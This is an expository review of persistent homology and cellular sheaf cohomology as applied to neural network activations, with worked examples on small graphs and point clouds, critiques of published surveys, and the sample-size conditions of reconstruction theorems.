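# Topology and sheaf cohomology applied to neural network representations: what has and has not been shown

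## Holes, cohomology and sheaves, with small worked examples

Algebraic topology describes shapes by features that survive bending and stretching, such as the number of separate pieces, loops or enclosed cavities. Sheaf theory attaches data to the parts of a space and tracks whether neighbouring data agree. Jean Leray laid its foundations in a prisoner-of-war camp in Austria, as Ayzenberg, Gebhart and colleagues recount in *Sheaf theory* (2025), a survey of its uses in computer science. Researchers have recently applied both fields to neural networks, to study what shape the vectors inside a network form and how consistent they are with one another.

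A neural network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up one vector for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that compute new ones. The vector looked up at the start is called the token embedding, and a vector computed at a later layer is called an activation. Both are representations of the input. Training determines these numbers and nobody chooses them by hand, which is why the representation is called learned and why its structure is an open question.

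Activation vectors collected over many inputs form a point cloud, a finite set of points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) ran 750 prompts through language models of one to seven billion parameters. They kept the activation at the last token of each prompt at five evenly spaced layers, which gave them a cloud of 750 points for each layer.

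The shape of such a cloud is worth studying because some of the things a network has to keep track of have a shape of their own. Days of the week repeat, so a circle is a natural place to store them, and a pair of independent angles would fit on the surface of a doughnut. If the activations for the seven days lie on a loop, that hints at how the network stores them, although the network may not use the loop. Malhotra and colleagues give another reason, which is that a model can change a good deal internally while the usual measures of its behaviour stay the same. Topology is also practical in high dimensions because the number of loops in a shape does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

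### Counting holes

A computer needs a finite description of a shape to count its holes. The usual description is a simplicial complex, which is a collection of points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional analogues that includes every face of each member. For example, if a triangle is in the collection, so are its three edges and three corners.

*A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology* (Otter, Porter and colleagues, 2015) defines holes in such a complex using linear algebra. The definition uses formal sums of edges, with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. The boundary of an edge is the sum of its two endpoints, and the boundary of a triangle is the sum of its three edges. If three edges join corners a, b and c with nothing in the middle, the sum ab + bc + ca has boundary (a + b) + (b + c) + (c + a), which is zero because every corner occurs twice. A sum with zero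 boundary is called a cycle. This cycle goes around a hole because the complex does not contain the filled triangle abc. If it did, the cycle would be the triangle's boundary and could be shrunk to a point across the interior.

In general, the homology of a complex in dimension p is the space of p-dimensional cycles modulo those that bound something of dimension p + 1. Its dimension is the Betti number b_p. The empty triangle has b1 = 1, and the filled one has b1 = 0. The Betti number b0 counts connected pieces, so it is 1 for both triangles, and b2 counts enclosed cavities.

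Cohomology runs the machinery in the other direction. It starts from numbers placed on the corners and produces a number on each edge, namely the difference between the two ends. As a matrix, this coboundary is the transpose of the boundary map, and a matrix has the same rank as its transpose. Write n_p for the number of p-dimensional pieces and ∂_p for the boundary map that starts from them. Both homology and cohomology in dimension p then have dimension

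n_p − rank ∂_p − rank ∂_(p+1).

Over a field (a number system in which one can divide by anything except zero, such as the real numbers), homology and cohomology count the same holes. A paper that reports the dimensions of a point cloud's cohomology is therefore reporting ordinary Betti numbers. The choice of field can change the count. The Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside, has b1 = 2 over a field where 1 + 1 = 0 and b1 = 1 over the real numbers.

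### Persistent homology and the four corners of a square

A point cloud is a finite set of isolated points, so whatever the data, it has as many pieces as points and no loops or other holes. Otter and colleagues write that such sets contain nothing of interest from a topological point of view. One therefore thickens the cloud, and because no single thickness is obviously right, one tries them all.

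The most common construction is the Vietoris-Rips complex. For a chosen distance ε, it joins two points by an edge if they are at most ε apart, and fills in a triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional piece when all its edges are present. As ε grows, pieces are added but never removed, so each hole can be tracked from the distance at which it appears (its birth) to the distance at which it is filled (its death). Persistent homology records these distances in a barcode, with one bar for each hole, running from birth to death. Malhotra and colleagues used this construction with straight-line distance and computed only connected pieces and loops. They used the Ripser software, which works over a field with a prime number of elements, not over the real numbers, according to the paper that describes it, *Ripser* (2019).

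Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form four separate pieces while ε is below 1, because no two are close enough to join. At ε = 1 all four sides appear and connect the points into a single loop. The diagonals appear when ε reaches their length, √2 (about 1.41). Every triangle among the four points then has all its edges and is filled in, so the loop disappears. The barcode for loops is a single bar from 1 to √2. The barcode for pieces has four bars that begin at 0, of which three end at 1 and one never ends.

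For any four points, Gómez and Mémoli (2021) show in *Curvature Sets Over Persistence Diagrams* that the loop is born at the length of the longest side and dies at the length of the shorter diagonal. If the first number is not smaller than the second, there is no loop. Three points never produce one. Applying this formula to a few shapes shows how much of a barcode is plain geometry. A rectangle of 1 by 2 has a loop from 2 to √5, about 2.24, so its bar is shorter than the square's although the rectangle is larger. A rhombus with a 60-degree angle has no bar, because its shorter diagonal equals its side. Gómez and Mémoli also prove that for four points in a plane the death can never exceed √2 times the birth, a limit that the square reaches.

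The corners of a regular hexagon with side 1 have a loop from 1 to √3, about 1.73, which is a longer bar than before. At √3 each corner connects to every other corner except the one opposite, and the complex becomes the surface of an octahedron. This surface encloses a cavity, which has its own bar from √3 to 2 by the six-point version of the same theorem. The cavity appears even though the six points lie in a flat plane, and no region of a plane can enclose a cavity. The bar correctly describes the Vietoris-Rips complex, but not any surface from which one might imagine the points were drawn. Whether a sample reveals the holes of an underlying space depends on conditions that theorems must state.

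Otter and colleagues note that people widely read long bars in a barcode as signal and short bars as noise, that this is not correct in general, and that few statistical tools exist for telling the two apart. Comparing bars between clouds of different sizes or spreads also needs caution, because doubling all distances in a cloud doubles every birth and death without changing its shape. The computation required also limits sample sizes, usually to hundreds or thousands of vectors. Gómez and Mémoli thought it unrealistic to compute the loops of more than a few thousand points, even with the best software of the time.

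### Cellular sheaves

Whereas persistent homology takes distances as its input, a cellular sheaf on a graph specifies how to compare data on neighbouring nodes. It assigns a vector space, called a stalk, to each node and each edge. It also assigns a linear map, called a restriction map, from each node's stalk to the stalk of each edge that touches the node. For example, suppose one node carries a length in metres and its neighbour carries a length in feet. The restriction maps multiply these by 100 and 30.48 respectively, so that both lengths are in centimetres on the edge and can be compared.

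The standard reference is Hansen and Ghrist (2018), in *Toward a Spectral Theory of Cellular Sheaves*, who treat not only graphs but spaces with higher-dimensional cells as well. Nearly everything in the work on neural networks needs graphs only. Choose a direction for each edge, write x for an assignment of one vector to every node, and let e be an edge from u to v. The coboundary δ sends x to its disagreement on each edge:

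(δx)_e = F_(v,e) x_v − F_(u,e) x_u,

where F_(v,e) is the restriction map from v to e. Four further objects come out of δ.

- H0 is the set of all x with δx = 0, that is, the node assignments that agree on every edge. Hansen and Ghrist call them global sections.
- H1 is the space of all edge assignments modulo those of the form δx. Two edge assignments count as the same element, or class, of H1 if they differ by the disagreement of some node vectors.
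- The sheaf Laplacian is the matrix L = δᵀδ.
- The disagreement energy of x is xᵀLx, which equals the squared length of δx, the total squared disagreement over all edges.

H0 always contains the zero assignment, because setting every node to zero satisfies every comparison. *Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes* (2026) notes that the useful question is whether H0 contains anything else.

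Papers on point clouds write H1 for the homology group whose dimension is the Betti number b1, while papers on sheaves write H1 for the quotient just defined. If every stalk is the real line and every restriction map is the identity, the sheaf coboundary is the ordinary coboundary of the graph, and the dimension of the sheaf H1 is b1, the graph's number of independent loops. With other maps, the dimension can differ from the number of loops.

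### A triangle with two sets of maps

Take a graph with three nodes, 1, 2 and 3, and an edge between each pair. Put the real line on every node and every edge and let all six restriction maps be the identity. An assignment is three numbers, and its disagreements are

x₂ − x₁ on edge 12, x₃ − x₂ on edge 23, x₁ − x₃ on edge 31.

All three disagreements are zero exactly when the three numbers are equal, so H0 has dimension 1. The disagreements always add up to zero, because each number occurs once with a plus and once with a minus. Conversely, any three edge numbers that add up to zero are the disagreements of some x. The class of an edge assignment (a, b, c) in H1 therefore depends only on the sum a + b + c, and H1 also has dimension 1. The assignment (1, 1, 1) has a nonzero class because its sum is 3. No x produces it, since node 2 would have to be one higher than node 1, node 3 one higher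 than node 2, and node 1 one higher than node 3.

Now suppose the map from node 1 to edge 31 multiplies by −1 and the other five maps stay the same. The disagreement on that edge becomes −x₁ − x₃. If node 1 has the value c, agreement on edges 12 and 23 means that nodes 2 and 3 also have the value c. Agreement on edge 31 then requires c = −c, so c is zero and H0 is 0. H1 is also 0, because the three disagreements no longer have to satisfy any relation, so we can solve for x given any three edge numbers. The net change to a vector carried around a loop is called the holonomy, and here it is a change of sign. Ayzenberg and colleagues give the same construction on a cycle of any length and call it a Möbius sheaf, after the strip with a half twist.

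The sheaf that permits consistent assignments has an H1 of dimension 1, and the sheaf that permits none has an H1 of zero, although the graph has one loop in both cases. This goes against how the literature often describes H1, as an obstruction that measures the failure of local data to fit together.

A loop is not even necessary for H1 to be nonzero. Take a single edge with the real line on both nodes and on the edge, and let both restriction maps be zero. Then δ is zero, no edge number other than 0 is a disagreement, and H1 has dimension 1 on a graph with no loop in it. Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, a mathematical design for systems that look up facts for a language model, make the same point with a less extreme example: two edges that meet at a common node, stalks of dimension 2, and maps of rank one. (Their example does need the two rank-one maps to have the same image. If the images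 are different lines, H1 is zero after all.)

### A disagreement is not a cohomology class

If the nodes of the triangle with identity maps have the values 5, −2 and 7, the disagreements around the triangle are −7, 9 and −2, and the energy is 49 + 81 + 4 = 134. Although the nodes disagree a good deal, the disagreements sum to −7 + 9 − 2 = 0, so their class in H1 is zero.

H1 is by definition the space of edge assignments, with every disagreement that comes from node vectors set to zero. Applying δ to activations on the nodes of any sheaf therefore gives zero in H1, however large the disagreement. The dimension of H1 depends only on the graph, the stalks and the restriction maps. Activations can influence it only if the analyst uses them to choose the graph or fit the maps.

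A nonzero class requires edge data from some other source. For example, three surveyors might each measure the height difference between a different pair of three hilltops. Their figures may not add up to zero around the triangle, and a nonzero sum gives a nonzero class in H1. Hansen and Ghrist describe how to isolate it. Every edge assignment on a graph splits in exactly one way into a disagreement δx and a perpendicular remainder, called the harmonic part, and the harmonic parts correspond one to one to the elements of H1. On the triangle with identity maps, the harmonic part assigns the average of the three figures to every edge. If the surveyors' figures are (4, 1, 1), the harmonic part is (2, 2, 2), and the remaining (2, −1, −1) can be produced by differences in height. The harmonic part accounts for 12 of the total squared length of 18, or two thirds.

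The energy and the dimension of H0 also measure different things, and Wang and Wu propose to report both. Zero energy means that the vectors currently on the nodes agree, while a nonzero H0 means that some nonzero assignment of vectors would agree, whatever is on the nodes now. For example, the numbers 5, −2 and 7 have high energy on a sheaf where putting 3 on every node would give zero energy. On the triangle with the reversed sign, the eigenvalues of the Laplacian are 1, 1 and 4, so the energy of any assignment is at least its squared length, and only the zero assignment has zero energy. For the triangle with identity maps, the eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3, and the eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0, together with the zero vector, form H0.

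In practice, the energy of real activations is never exactly zero, and the fitted maps seldom leave an exact kernel. Researchers therefore look at small eigenvalues instead of zero ones, and at large energies instead of cohomology classes. This is reasonable with noisy data, but rescaling a stalk changes the eigenvalues and energies, while the dimensions of H0 and H1 stay the same. The eigenvalues and energies are measurements of size, so like any such measurements they have to be compared with a control.

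### What counting alone forces

The dimensions of H0 and H1 are tied together. Let D_nodes be the sum of the dimensions of all node stalks, D_edges the same sum for the edges, and r the rank of δ. The vectors that δ sends to zero form a space of dimension D_nodes − r, which is H0. The disagreements form a space of dimension r, so dividing them out of the edge assignments leaves D_edges − r, which is H1. Subtract:

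dim H0 − dim H1 = D_nodes − D_edges.

The rank cancels in dim H0 − dim H1, so this difference does not depend on the restriction maps. For the triangle, the vertex stalks and the edge stalks each have total dimension 3, so H0 and H1 must have the same dimension, which was 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

In a graph of ten nodes, with every pair joined by an edge and every stalk of dimension 8, the node stalks have total dimension 80 and the 45 edge stalks have total dimension 360. H1 therefore has dimension at least 360 − 80 = 280, whether the maps are random, fitted to a trained model or fitted to a model full of noise. Wang and Wu make this point about their retrieval graphs and conclude that a positive H1 is vacuous as a test of consistency whenever the edge total exceeds the node total. They add that when the totals are equal, a positive H1 means that nonzero consistent assignments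 exist. Their example is a triangle with stalks of dimension 3, where H0 and H1 both have dimension 3 if the maps are consistent around the loop, and both have dimension 0 if the maps are generically inconsistent.

Their argument can be taken further. The analyst's choice of graph and stalks fixes the right-hand side of the identity, so the dimension of H1 on a graph is the dimension of H0 plus a known constant. Once the dimension of H0 is reported, the dimension of H1 adds no information about the model, although a particular class in H1, computed from particular edge data, can.

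H0, the space of consistent assignments, can also be large simply because the comparisons are few or coarse. Suppose two nodes each carry an activation of 768 numbers, and the edge between them has a stalk of dimension 128. The edge imposes at most 128 independent linear constraints on the 1,536 numbers at the nodes, so H0 has dimension at least 1,408.

### Point clouds, graphs and disagreements on the same data

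The definitions describe three things that the literature often conflates: the shape of a point cloud, the shape of a graph that the analyst builds on it, and the size of a disagreement. We can compute all three for the four corners of the unit square. We treat the corners as four activations with two coordinates each, connect them in several ways, and assign the plane to every node and edge, with identity maps from nodes to edges.

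| Graph on the four corners | Loop in the point cloud | Loops in the graph (b1) | dim H1 of the sheaf | Disagreement energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sides, as an open path | 1 to √2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Four sides | 1 to √2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Two opposite sides and both diagonals | 1 to √2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| All six pairs | 1 to √2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The four activations are the same in every row, so the bar of the point cloud is too. The number of loops in the graph ranges from 0 to 3 and depends only on which edges the analyst chooses. If the four points were placed at random, the loop counts would stay the same, but the energies would change and the bar might vanish. If the sides of the square were halved, the bar would run from 0.5 to about 0.71 and every energy would fall to a quarter of its value, but the b1 and H1 columns would not change. In every row, the disagreement of the four activations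 is zero in H1.

The loop counts in the table also depend on the choice to leave triangles unfilled. The graph with all six pairs has three independent loops, but the Vietoris-Rips construction would fill its triangles and remove all three loops.

Published work does not always use separate names for these things. Ayzenberg and colleagues observed in 2025 that sheaf cohomology above H0 was typically absent from deep learning, outside the computation of persistent homology. Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, build a graph in which each edge joins the activations of two sentences that paraphrase each other, and they refer to a language model's "H1 directions". Their graph has no loops and each restriction map is onto its edge stalk, so H1 is zero. They explain that the label is a mnemonic for the directions of high disagreement and "not a cohomology class".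 These directions belong in the last column of the table, although their name comes from the column before it.

Grant and Wang obtain loops by stacking layers. They place a node for every sentence at every layer, join the two paraphrases of a pair within each layer, and join each sentence to itself in the next layer. With N pairs and L layers, the graph has 2NL nodes, NL + 2N(L − 1) edges and N separate pieces, one for each pair. The number of independent loops in a graph is its edges minus its nodes plus its pieces, which here is N(L − 1). Thirty pairs and two layers therefore give 30 loops, for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B alike, because the count doesn't depend on the activations. The harmonic part of the edge data that Grant and Wang place on this graph does vary between models. It can be nonzero only because their comparison between layers includes a rotation fitted to the activations, whereas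 the underlying sheaf uses identity maps. If the fitted rotation were the identity, the edge data would be differences between node vectors, and the harmonic part would be zero.

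## What the published surveys cover and conclude

Three surveys map most of the ground between the definitions above and the studies that use them. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, cover persistent homology and related tools, together known as topological data analysis, in neural networks of all kinds. Sekuloski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Topological Data Analysis for Explainable Large Language Models*, look at the same tools as a means of explaining language models. The 2025 survey by Ayzenberg and colleagues is about sheaves. (Uchendu and Le (2024), in *Unveiling Topological Structures from Language*, also review topological data analysis, in language processing generally.)

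### Scope and selection

The survey by Ballester and colleagues ends with a table of 40 articles in four domains. Of these, 27 concern internal representations, activations and weights, and 11 concern input and output spaces, including decision regions (the sets of inputs to which a classifier gives the same label). Three concern training dynamics, including two that also count among the 27, and one concerns architecture. The authors kept mostly to peer-reviewed papers and left out networks designed for topological data and most work that builds topology into a training objective.

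The single article on architecture treats a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. It ignores the weights, so training doesn't change the number of holes, which in a graph are independent loops. For example, a fully connected network with layers of 3, 4, 2 and 1 neurons has 10 nodes and 22 edges, which gives 22 − 10 + 1 = 13 loops both before and after training. Ballester and colleagues conclude that such counts capture little about a network beyond its width and depth.

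Sekuloski and colleagues followed a formal protocol for a scoping review, a type of review that maps what researchers have tried. They searched six databases for work from January 2018 to August 2025 and added six records from other sources, for a total of 451. After removing duplicates, they screened the remaining 210, read 99 articles in full and kept 26. Seven of the 26 also appear in the table of 40, so the two surveys together list 59 different works.

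The deep learning chapter of the survey by Ayzenberg and colleagues discusses about 25 works that use sheaves. They describe no search procedure, give no total for the whole survey, and say their list of applications is probably incomplete.

### Tools and models

Persistent homology is the main tool in both surveys of topological data analysis. The most common alternative is Mapper, which turns a point cloud into a graph. The analyst chooses a function on the points, such as the length of each activation vector, and divides its range into overlapping intervals. A clustering algorithm then groups the points whose values fall in each interval. Mapper draws a node for each cluster and an edge between any two clusters that share points. A loop in this graph is not the same as a bar in a barcode, and it can disappear when the analyst changes the function, the intervals or the clustering.

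Sekuloski and colleagues classify 12 of their 26 studies as full persistent homology, nine as approximations or summaries of it, and five as something else. Some of these classifications are questionable. The 12 include the exploration tools TopoAct and TopoBERT and a study of adversarial training, but Ballester and colleagues describe all three as using Mapper. The five include neural persistence, which Sekuloski and colleagues themselves describe as applying persistent homology to a network's weights.

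Several patterns in the text of the review also disagree with the tables in which it classifies each study:

| Pattern | Stated in the text | Count from the review's tables |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with full persistent homology | about 42% | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Studies with persistent homology in any form | nearly two thirds | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| Studies with full persistent homology that aim at "implicit" interpretability | more than 80% | 7 of 12 (58%) |
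| Studies with "explicit" explanations and moderate or high scalability | over 70% | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Type of hole | mostly pieces, less often loops | pieces in 13 of 22, loops in 19 of 22 |

An "implicit" explanation here uses topology to describe or diagnose a model's internal structure, while an "explicit" one uses it to explain the model to people. Sekuloski and colleagues conclude that full persistent homology is associated with implicit explanations, and that Mapper and less computationally demanding approximations are associated with explicit ones. Their table supports this only weakly, since of the seven studies with explicit explanations, three use full persistent homology, three approximate it and one uses Mapper. Their tables do support another conclusion, that the field has hardly looked beyond loops, since none of the 22 studies with a listed dimension is about enclosed cavities.

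Only four of the 26 studies fall into the review's category of large language models. Ten concern other transformers (the architecture behind most current language models), and four concern BERT, a 2018 transformer that is small by today's standards. Seven are not tied to any type of network, and one is about image networks. The authors justify this range by arguing that the methods depend on the structure of representation spaces and would transfer to larger models. It is plausible that the methods would transfer, but finding a loop in BERT's representations is not evidence that a newer model has one.

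Six of the 22 studies analyse only attention graphs, not point clouds of activations. The nodes of an attention graph are the tokens of a text, and the edges reflect how strongly the model draws on one token when it processes another. A loop in such a graph is a pattern of connections within one text, so it does not show that activations for many inputs lie on a circle.

The older survey covers models even further from current ones. Ballester and colleagues write that most of the experiments used fully connected or convolutional networks (the latter are a standard design for images). Many of the test sets were small image collections such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Only one of the 40 one-line summaries in their table mentions transformers.

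### Sheaves as components of a network

Of the roughly 25 works in the deep-learning chapter by Ayzenberg and colleagues, 15 concern network architectures or ways to learn a sheaf, mostly for graph data. In a graph neural network, each node repeatedly updates its vector using the vectors of its neighbours. The simplest versions make neighbouring vectors more similar, which can do harm when connected nodes belong to different categories. A sheaf network first applies restriction maps to the vectors, so the mapped vectors of two neighbours can match on their shared edge even when the original vectors are quite different.

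Seven more works are applications, including film recommendation, document summarization and the joint training of models on separate devices. In most of the 22 works, the designers built the sheaf into the network. Good accuracy may show that the sheaf helps with the task, but it cannot show that a network trained without a sheaf contains one.

The last three works deal with representation learning and interpretability. Two of them, by Gebhart (also an author of the survey) and co-workers, concern knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. They show that many existing methods for turning such a graph into vectors already amount to learning a sheaf. The entity vectors are the node assignment, the relations supply the restriction maps, and many of the training objectives reduce the disagreement energy. The third, by Kvinge and colleagues, is closer to a measurement. It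 compares the models fitted to overlapping subsets of a dataset and uses the inconsistencies to find groups of data on which the fit changes.

The chapter also covers work by Huntsman and colleagues, who used a language model to judge whether nearby passages of a document were consistent, and a sheaf to combine the judgments. That sheaf describes the document and the judgments, not the model's activations. As the survey describes them, none of the 25 works builds a sheaf on the activations of a trained language model to study the model, though Grant and Wang later did.

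Ayzenberg and colleagues also describe a setting in which H1 does act as an obstruction, where part of the data has consistent values and the question is whether the rest can be filled in consistently. For example, suppose each node of a triangle has two numbers, h and s. All restriction maps are the identity except the one from node 1 to edge 31, which sends (h, s) to (h + s, s). Setting s = 1 at every node is consistent for s, but agreement on h would require both h₁ = h₂ = h₃ and h₁ + 1 = h₃, which is impossible. If every h is zero, the disagreements in h are 0, 0 and 1. Their sum is not zero, so they give a nonzero class in H1 of the sheaf for h alone, which has identity maps on the triangle. (The survey's formula names H1 of the full sheaf here, but the obstruction lies in H1 of the smaller one.) The survey cites uses in signal sampling, constraint problems and quantum systems, but not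 in deep learning.

New architectures have appeared since. *Sheaf-MPNN* (2026), a software library for sheaf networks, cites five more variants dated 2026 and a benchmark paper.

### Cost, distance and simpler explanations

All three surveys identify computational demands as a limitation. According to Ballester and colleagues, the worst-case time needed to track connected pieces grows with about the square of the number of points. For loops and higher-dimensional holes, it grows with roughly the 2.4th power of the number of edges, triangles and other parts of the complex. Sekuloski and colleagues put the worst case at the cube of the number of points, which is too low for loops because the number of triangles alone grows that fast. Each cloud of 750 activations that Malhotra and colleagues analysed contains about 281,000 pairs of points and 70 million possible triangles, though good software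 avoids much of this work in practice. For sheaf networks, Ayzenberg and colleagues report that most tests used fairly small graphs, and they list handling graphs of more than a million nodes as an open problem.

A barcode also depends on the distance the analyst chooses. Sekuloski and colleagues point out that transformer activations often vary much more in some directions than in others, and that few studies examine how this affects the holes they find. Cosine distance, a common alternative to straight-line distance, depends only on the angle between two vectors. Two activations that point the same way and have lengths 1 and 10 are 9 apart in a straight line, but their cosine distance is zero.

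Persistence entropy summarizes how evenly the total length of the bars is spread among them. It does not depend on their scale, but it does depend on the number of features. For example, n bars of equal length have an entropy of log n, which is 2.3 for 10 bars and 4.6 for 100. Sekuloski and colleagues incorrectly state that persistence entropy is independent of the number of features, which would make it safe to compare across layers.

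The most damaging result in the survey by Ballester and colleagues concerns neural persistence, a measure from one of the field's most influential papers. Girrbach and colleagues re-examined it and found that simpler, non-topological statistics of the weights capture most of its information. Ballester and colleagues therefore ask for more ablation studies, which remove part of a method to see whether the result still holds. They also discuss two conflicting results. Naitzat and colleagues found that successive layers simplify the topology of the data, while Wheeler and colleagues found the opposite. Ballester and colleagues suggest that the experiments may have been too simple to settle the matter. Yet they close by calling topological data analysis an essential tool for people who work with deep learning, which is a stronger claim than the evidence they review supports.

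Ayzenberg and colleagues are more cautious about their own subject. They write that most applications report a gain in accuracy or a similar metric, and that such metrics depend on many things that have little to do with topology. They find it hard to say how much of a gain is due to the sheaf, or whether the gain is worth the extra computation.

### Study quality, null controls and causal tests

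A survey can show which methods researchers have tried and on which models. The number of studies of a method is poor evidence that it works, especially when the selection favours positive results. Sekuloski and colleagues excluded articles that did not establish a clear connection between topology and interpretability. This criterion could have excluded studies that looked for such a connection and found none.

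None of the three surveys systematically checks whether studies used null controls, such as the same measurement on shuffled data, or causal tests, in which researchers change a structure inside the model and observe the effect on its output. Sekuloski and colleagues state that they made no formal assessment of quality or risk of bias, which is normal for a scoping review. To describe how much the studies vary, they did score each one from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, including open data, reproducibility and rigour of evaluation, but none of the criteria covers null controls or causal tests. They gave 15 of the 26 studies full marks for rigour, although they note that formal hypothesis tests are rare in this literature. They also found no reported correlation coefficients between persistence measures and standard measures of a model's uncertainty, despite frequent suggestions that the two are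 related.

As a remedy, the authors recommend a permutation test for comparing, say, activations on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. One computes a distance between the barcodes of the two groups, shuffles the group labels many times, and recomputes the distance after each shuffle. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original) / (1 + number of shuffles),

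so 999 shuffles can give a value no lower than 0.001. This would be an improvement, but a low p-value would not have to mean that the holes differ. If both groups lie on circles and one circle is twice as wide as the other, the test will detect the difference given enough points, even though each group has exactly one loop. Nor does the test show whether a loop in either group is more than noise, which would need a control without the loop.

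Explainable Mapper, which received the highest score of the 26, comes closest to a causal test in the review. Its users propose an explanation for a region of a Mapper graph, and automated agents alter the input text to see whether the explanation still holds. This tests an explanation of what the inputs in that region have in common, but it does not alter the activations directly, so it cannot show whether the model uses the shape that Mapper found.

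## What the theorems guarantee, and under which conditions

A barcode describes the complex that software builds on a sample. Researchers usually want to learn about the space the sample came from, such as a circle of activations for the days of the week. Three theorems connect the barcode to that space, but each has conditions that real activations may not meet. A few other results concern what a network's layers do to holes, and two recent constructions turn a whole network into a sheaf.

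### The nerve theorem and the stability theorem

The Čech complex records how balls of radius r around the data points overlap. It has an edge for every two balls that meet, a triangle for every three balls with a point in common, and so on. A record of overlaps like this is called a nerve. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) states the nerve theorem, which guarantees that the nerve has the same holes as the union of the sets if every nonempty overlap can shrink to a point within itself. Overlaps of balls meet this condition because they are convex. *Persistent Stiefel-Whitney Classes of Tangent Bundles* (2025) uses the theorem to pass from a finite complex to the union of balls.

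Nearly all the studies of neural networks use the Vietoris-Rips complex, which depends only on the distances between pairs of points and so is not a nerve of balls. For three points at distance 1 from one another, balls of radius 0.5 touch in pairs but leave a gap in the middle until the radius reaches about 0.58. The Čech complex, which is the nerve of these balls, has a loop between these two radii, but the Vietoris-Rips complex of the same points never has one. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* (2018), a survey of ways to recover the equations and shape of a set from sample points, explains that people prefer Vietoris-Rips because Čech complexes take a lot of computation.

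Points that are pairwise within a distance ε always fit in a ball of radius ε/√2. This guarantees that any Vietoris-Rips bar whose death is more than √2 times its birth comes from a hole in the union of balls at some radius. The guarantee does not cover bars with smaller death-to-birth ratios, such as the false cavity of the regular hexagon, which ran from √3 to 2, a ratio of about 1.15.

The stability theorem of Cohen-Steiner and co-workers limits how much a barcode can change when the data change. To measure the change, one pairs up the bars of the two barcodes and counts any unpaired bar as a change of half its length. If no point of a cloud moves by more than η, no distance between two points changes by more than 2η. The endpoints of the paired Vietoris-Rips bars then shift by at most 2η, and only bars of length 4η or less can appear or vanish. The loop of the unit square has a bar of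 length 0.41, so it survives if every corner moves by less than 0.10.

This theorem limits the effect of small errors, but it cannot show that the original bar reflected a real hole. It also gives little protection against a single large error. For a densely sampled circle of radius 1, the loop's bar runs from almost 0 to about 1.73. Adding one stray point at the centre ends the bar at 1, because at that distance the stray point connects to all the others and the loop fills in.

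### How many points a circle needs

The third theorem comes from Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2008), *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, which showed that the holes of the manifold itself can be found from a dense enough sample on or near it. The required density depends on the manifold's reach, the largest distance within which every point has exactly one closest point on the manifold. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, since its centre is equally close to every point on it. Sharp bends and narrow bottlenecks make the reach smaller. If two strands of a curve run 0.2 apart, the point halfway between them has two closest points, so the reach is at most 0.1. Two crossing lines have reach zero, as does any shape with a corner, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

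If the sample lies exactly on the manifold, every point of the manifold must have a sample point within a certain fraction of the reach. This fraction was about 0.39 in the original result, and Attali, Dal Poz Kouřimská and colleagues raised it to 2 − √2, or about 0.59, in *Tight Bounds for the Learning of Homotopy* (2022). If the sample points may also lie off the manifold by up to the same distance, the limit for both distances is 3 − √8, or about 0.17, of the reach. Under these conditions, there is a radius at which the union of balls has exactly the same holes as the manifold. Attali and colleagues also constructed examples of dimension 2 and higher in which no radius works once the limits are exceeded.

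Six equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1 meet the condition, because every point on the circle is within 0.52 of a sample. With five, that distance rises to 0.62, which is too large. Yet three equally spaced points are enough to recover the circle's loop, since the union of balls around them has a loop for every radius between 0.87 and 1. The theorem requires denser sampling because it must hold for every manifold with the same reach.

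Real samples are not equally spaced. For m points drawn at random from a uniform distribution on a manifold of dimension d, volume ν and reach τ, *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* gives a version of the theorem that one can evaluate directly. Set β = 16^d ν / τ^d. Balls of radius τ/4 then give the right homology with probability at least 1 − p if

m > β (log β + d + log(1/p)).

For the circle, d = 1, τ = 1 and ν = 2π, so β is about 100.5. A guarantee of 95% means p = 0.05, and the three terms in the brackets are 4.61, 1 and 3.00. Their sum times β is 865.2, so 866 points are enough. The same calculation for other shapes with reach 1 gives:

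| Shape | Dimension | Points for a 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 866 |
| Ordinary sphere | 2 | about 42,000 |
| Torus formed by two independent circles | 2 | about 144,000 |
| Three-dimensional sphere | 3 | about 1.4 million |
| Four-dimensional sphere | 4 | about 37 million |

The survey's example, a four-dimensional manifold of reach 1 and volume 1,000, needs 1.59 billion points for a 90% guarantee. The clouds of 750 activations that Malhotra and colleagues analysed contain fewer points than the formula requires, even if the activations lie exactly on a circle.

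These numbers are sufficient but much larger than necessary. With the limit of 0.59 from Attali and colleagues, a random sample on the unit circle works if it leaves no empty arc longer than about 68 degrees. By the standard formula for the largest gap between random points on a circle, 32 points achieve this with 95% probability, so the sample-size formula gives about 27 times as many points as needed. The number needed does grow with dimension, because covering a d-dimensional shape with balls of half the radius takes roughly 2^d times as many points.

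The formula contains the dimension of the manifold but not that of the surrounding space, so a circle in 768 dimensions needs no more points than a circle in the plane. But the theorem assumes that the points are sampled uniformly from a manifold whose reach is known. Whether token embeddings come from a manifold at all needs a separate test. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* notes that data rarely satisfy the hypotheses in practice.

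### Noise in hundreds of dimensions

The number of surrounding dimensions does matter when there is noise. Suppose each point of a unit circle receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of D coordinates. The noise moves a point by about σ√D. To keep this displacement within 0.17 times the reach, σ can be at most 0.024 in 50 dimensions and 0.006 in 768.

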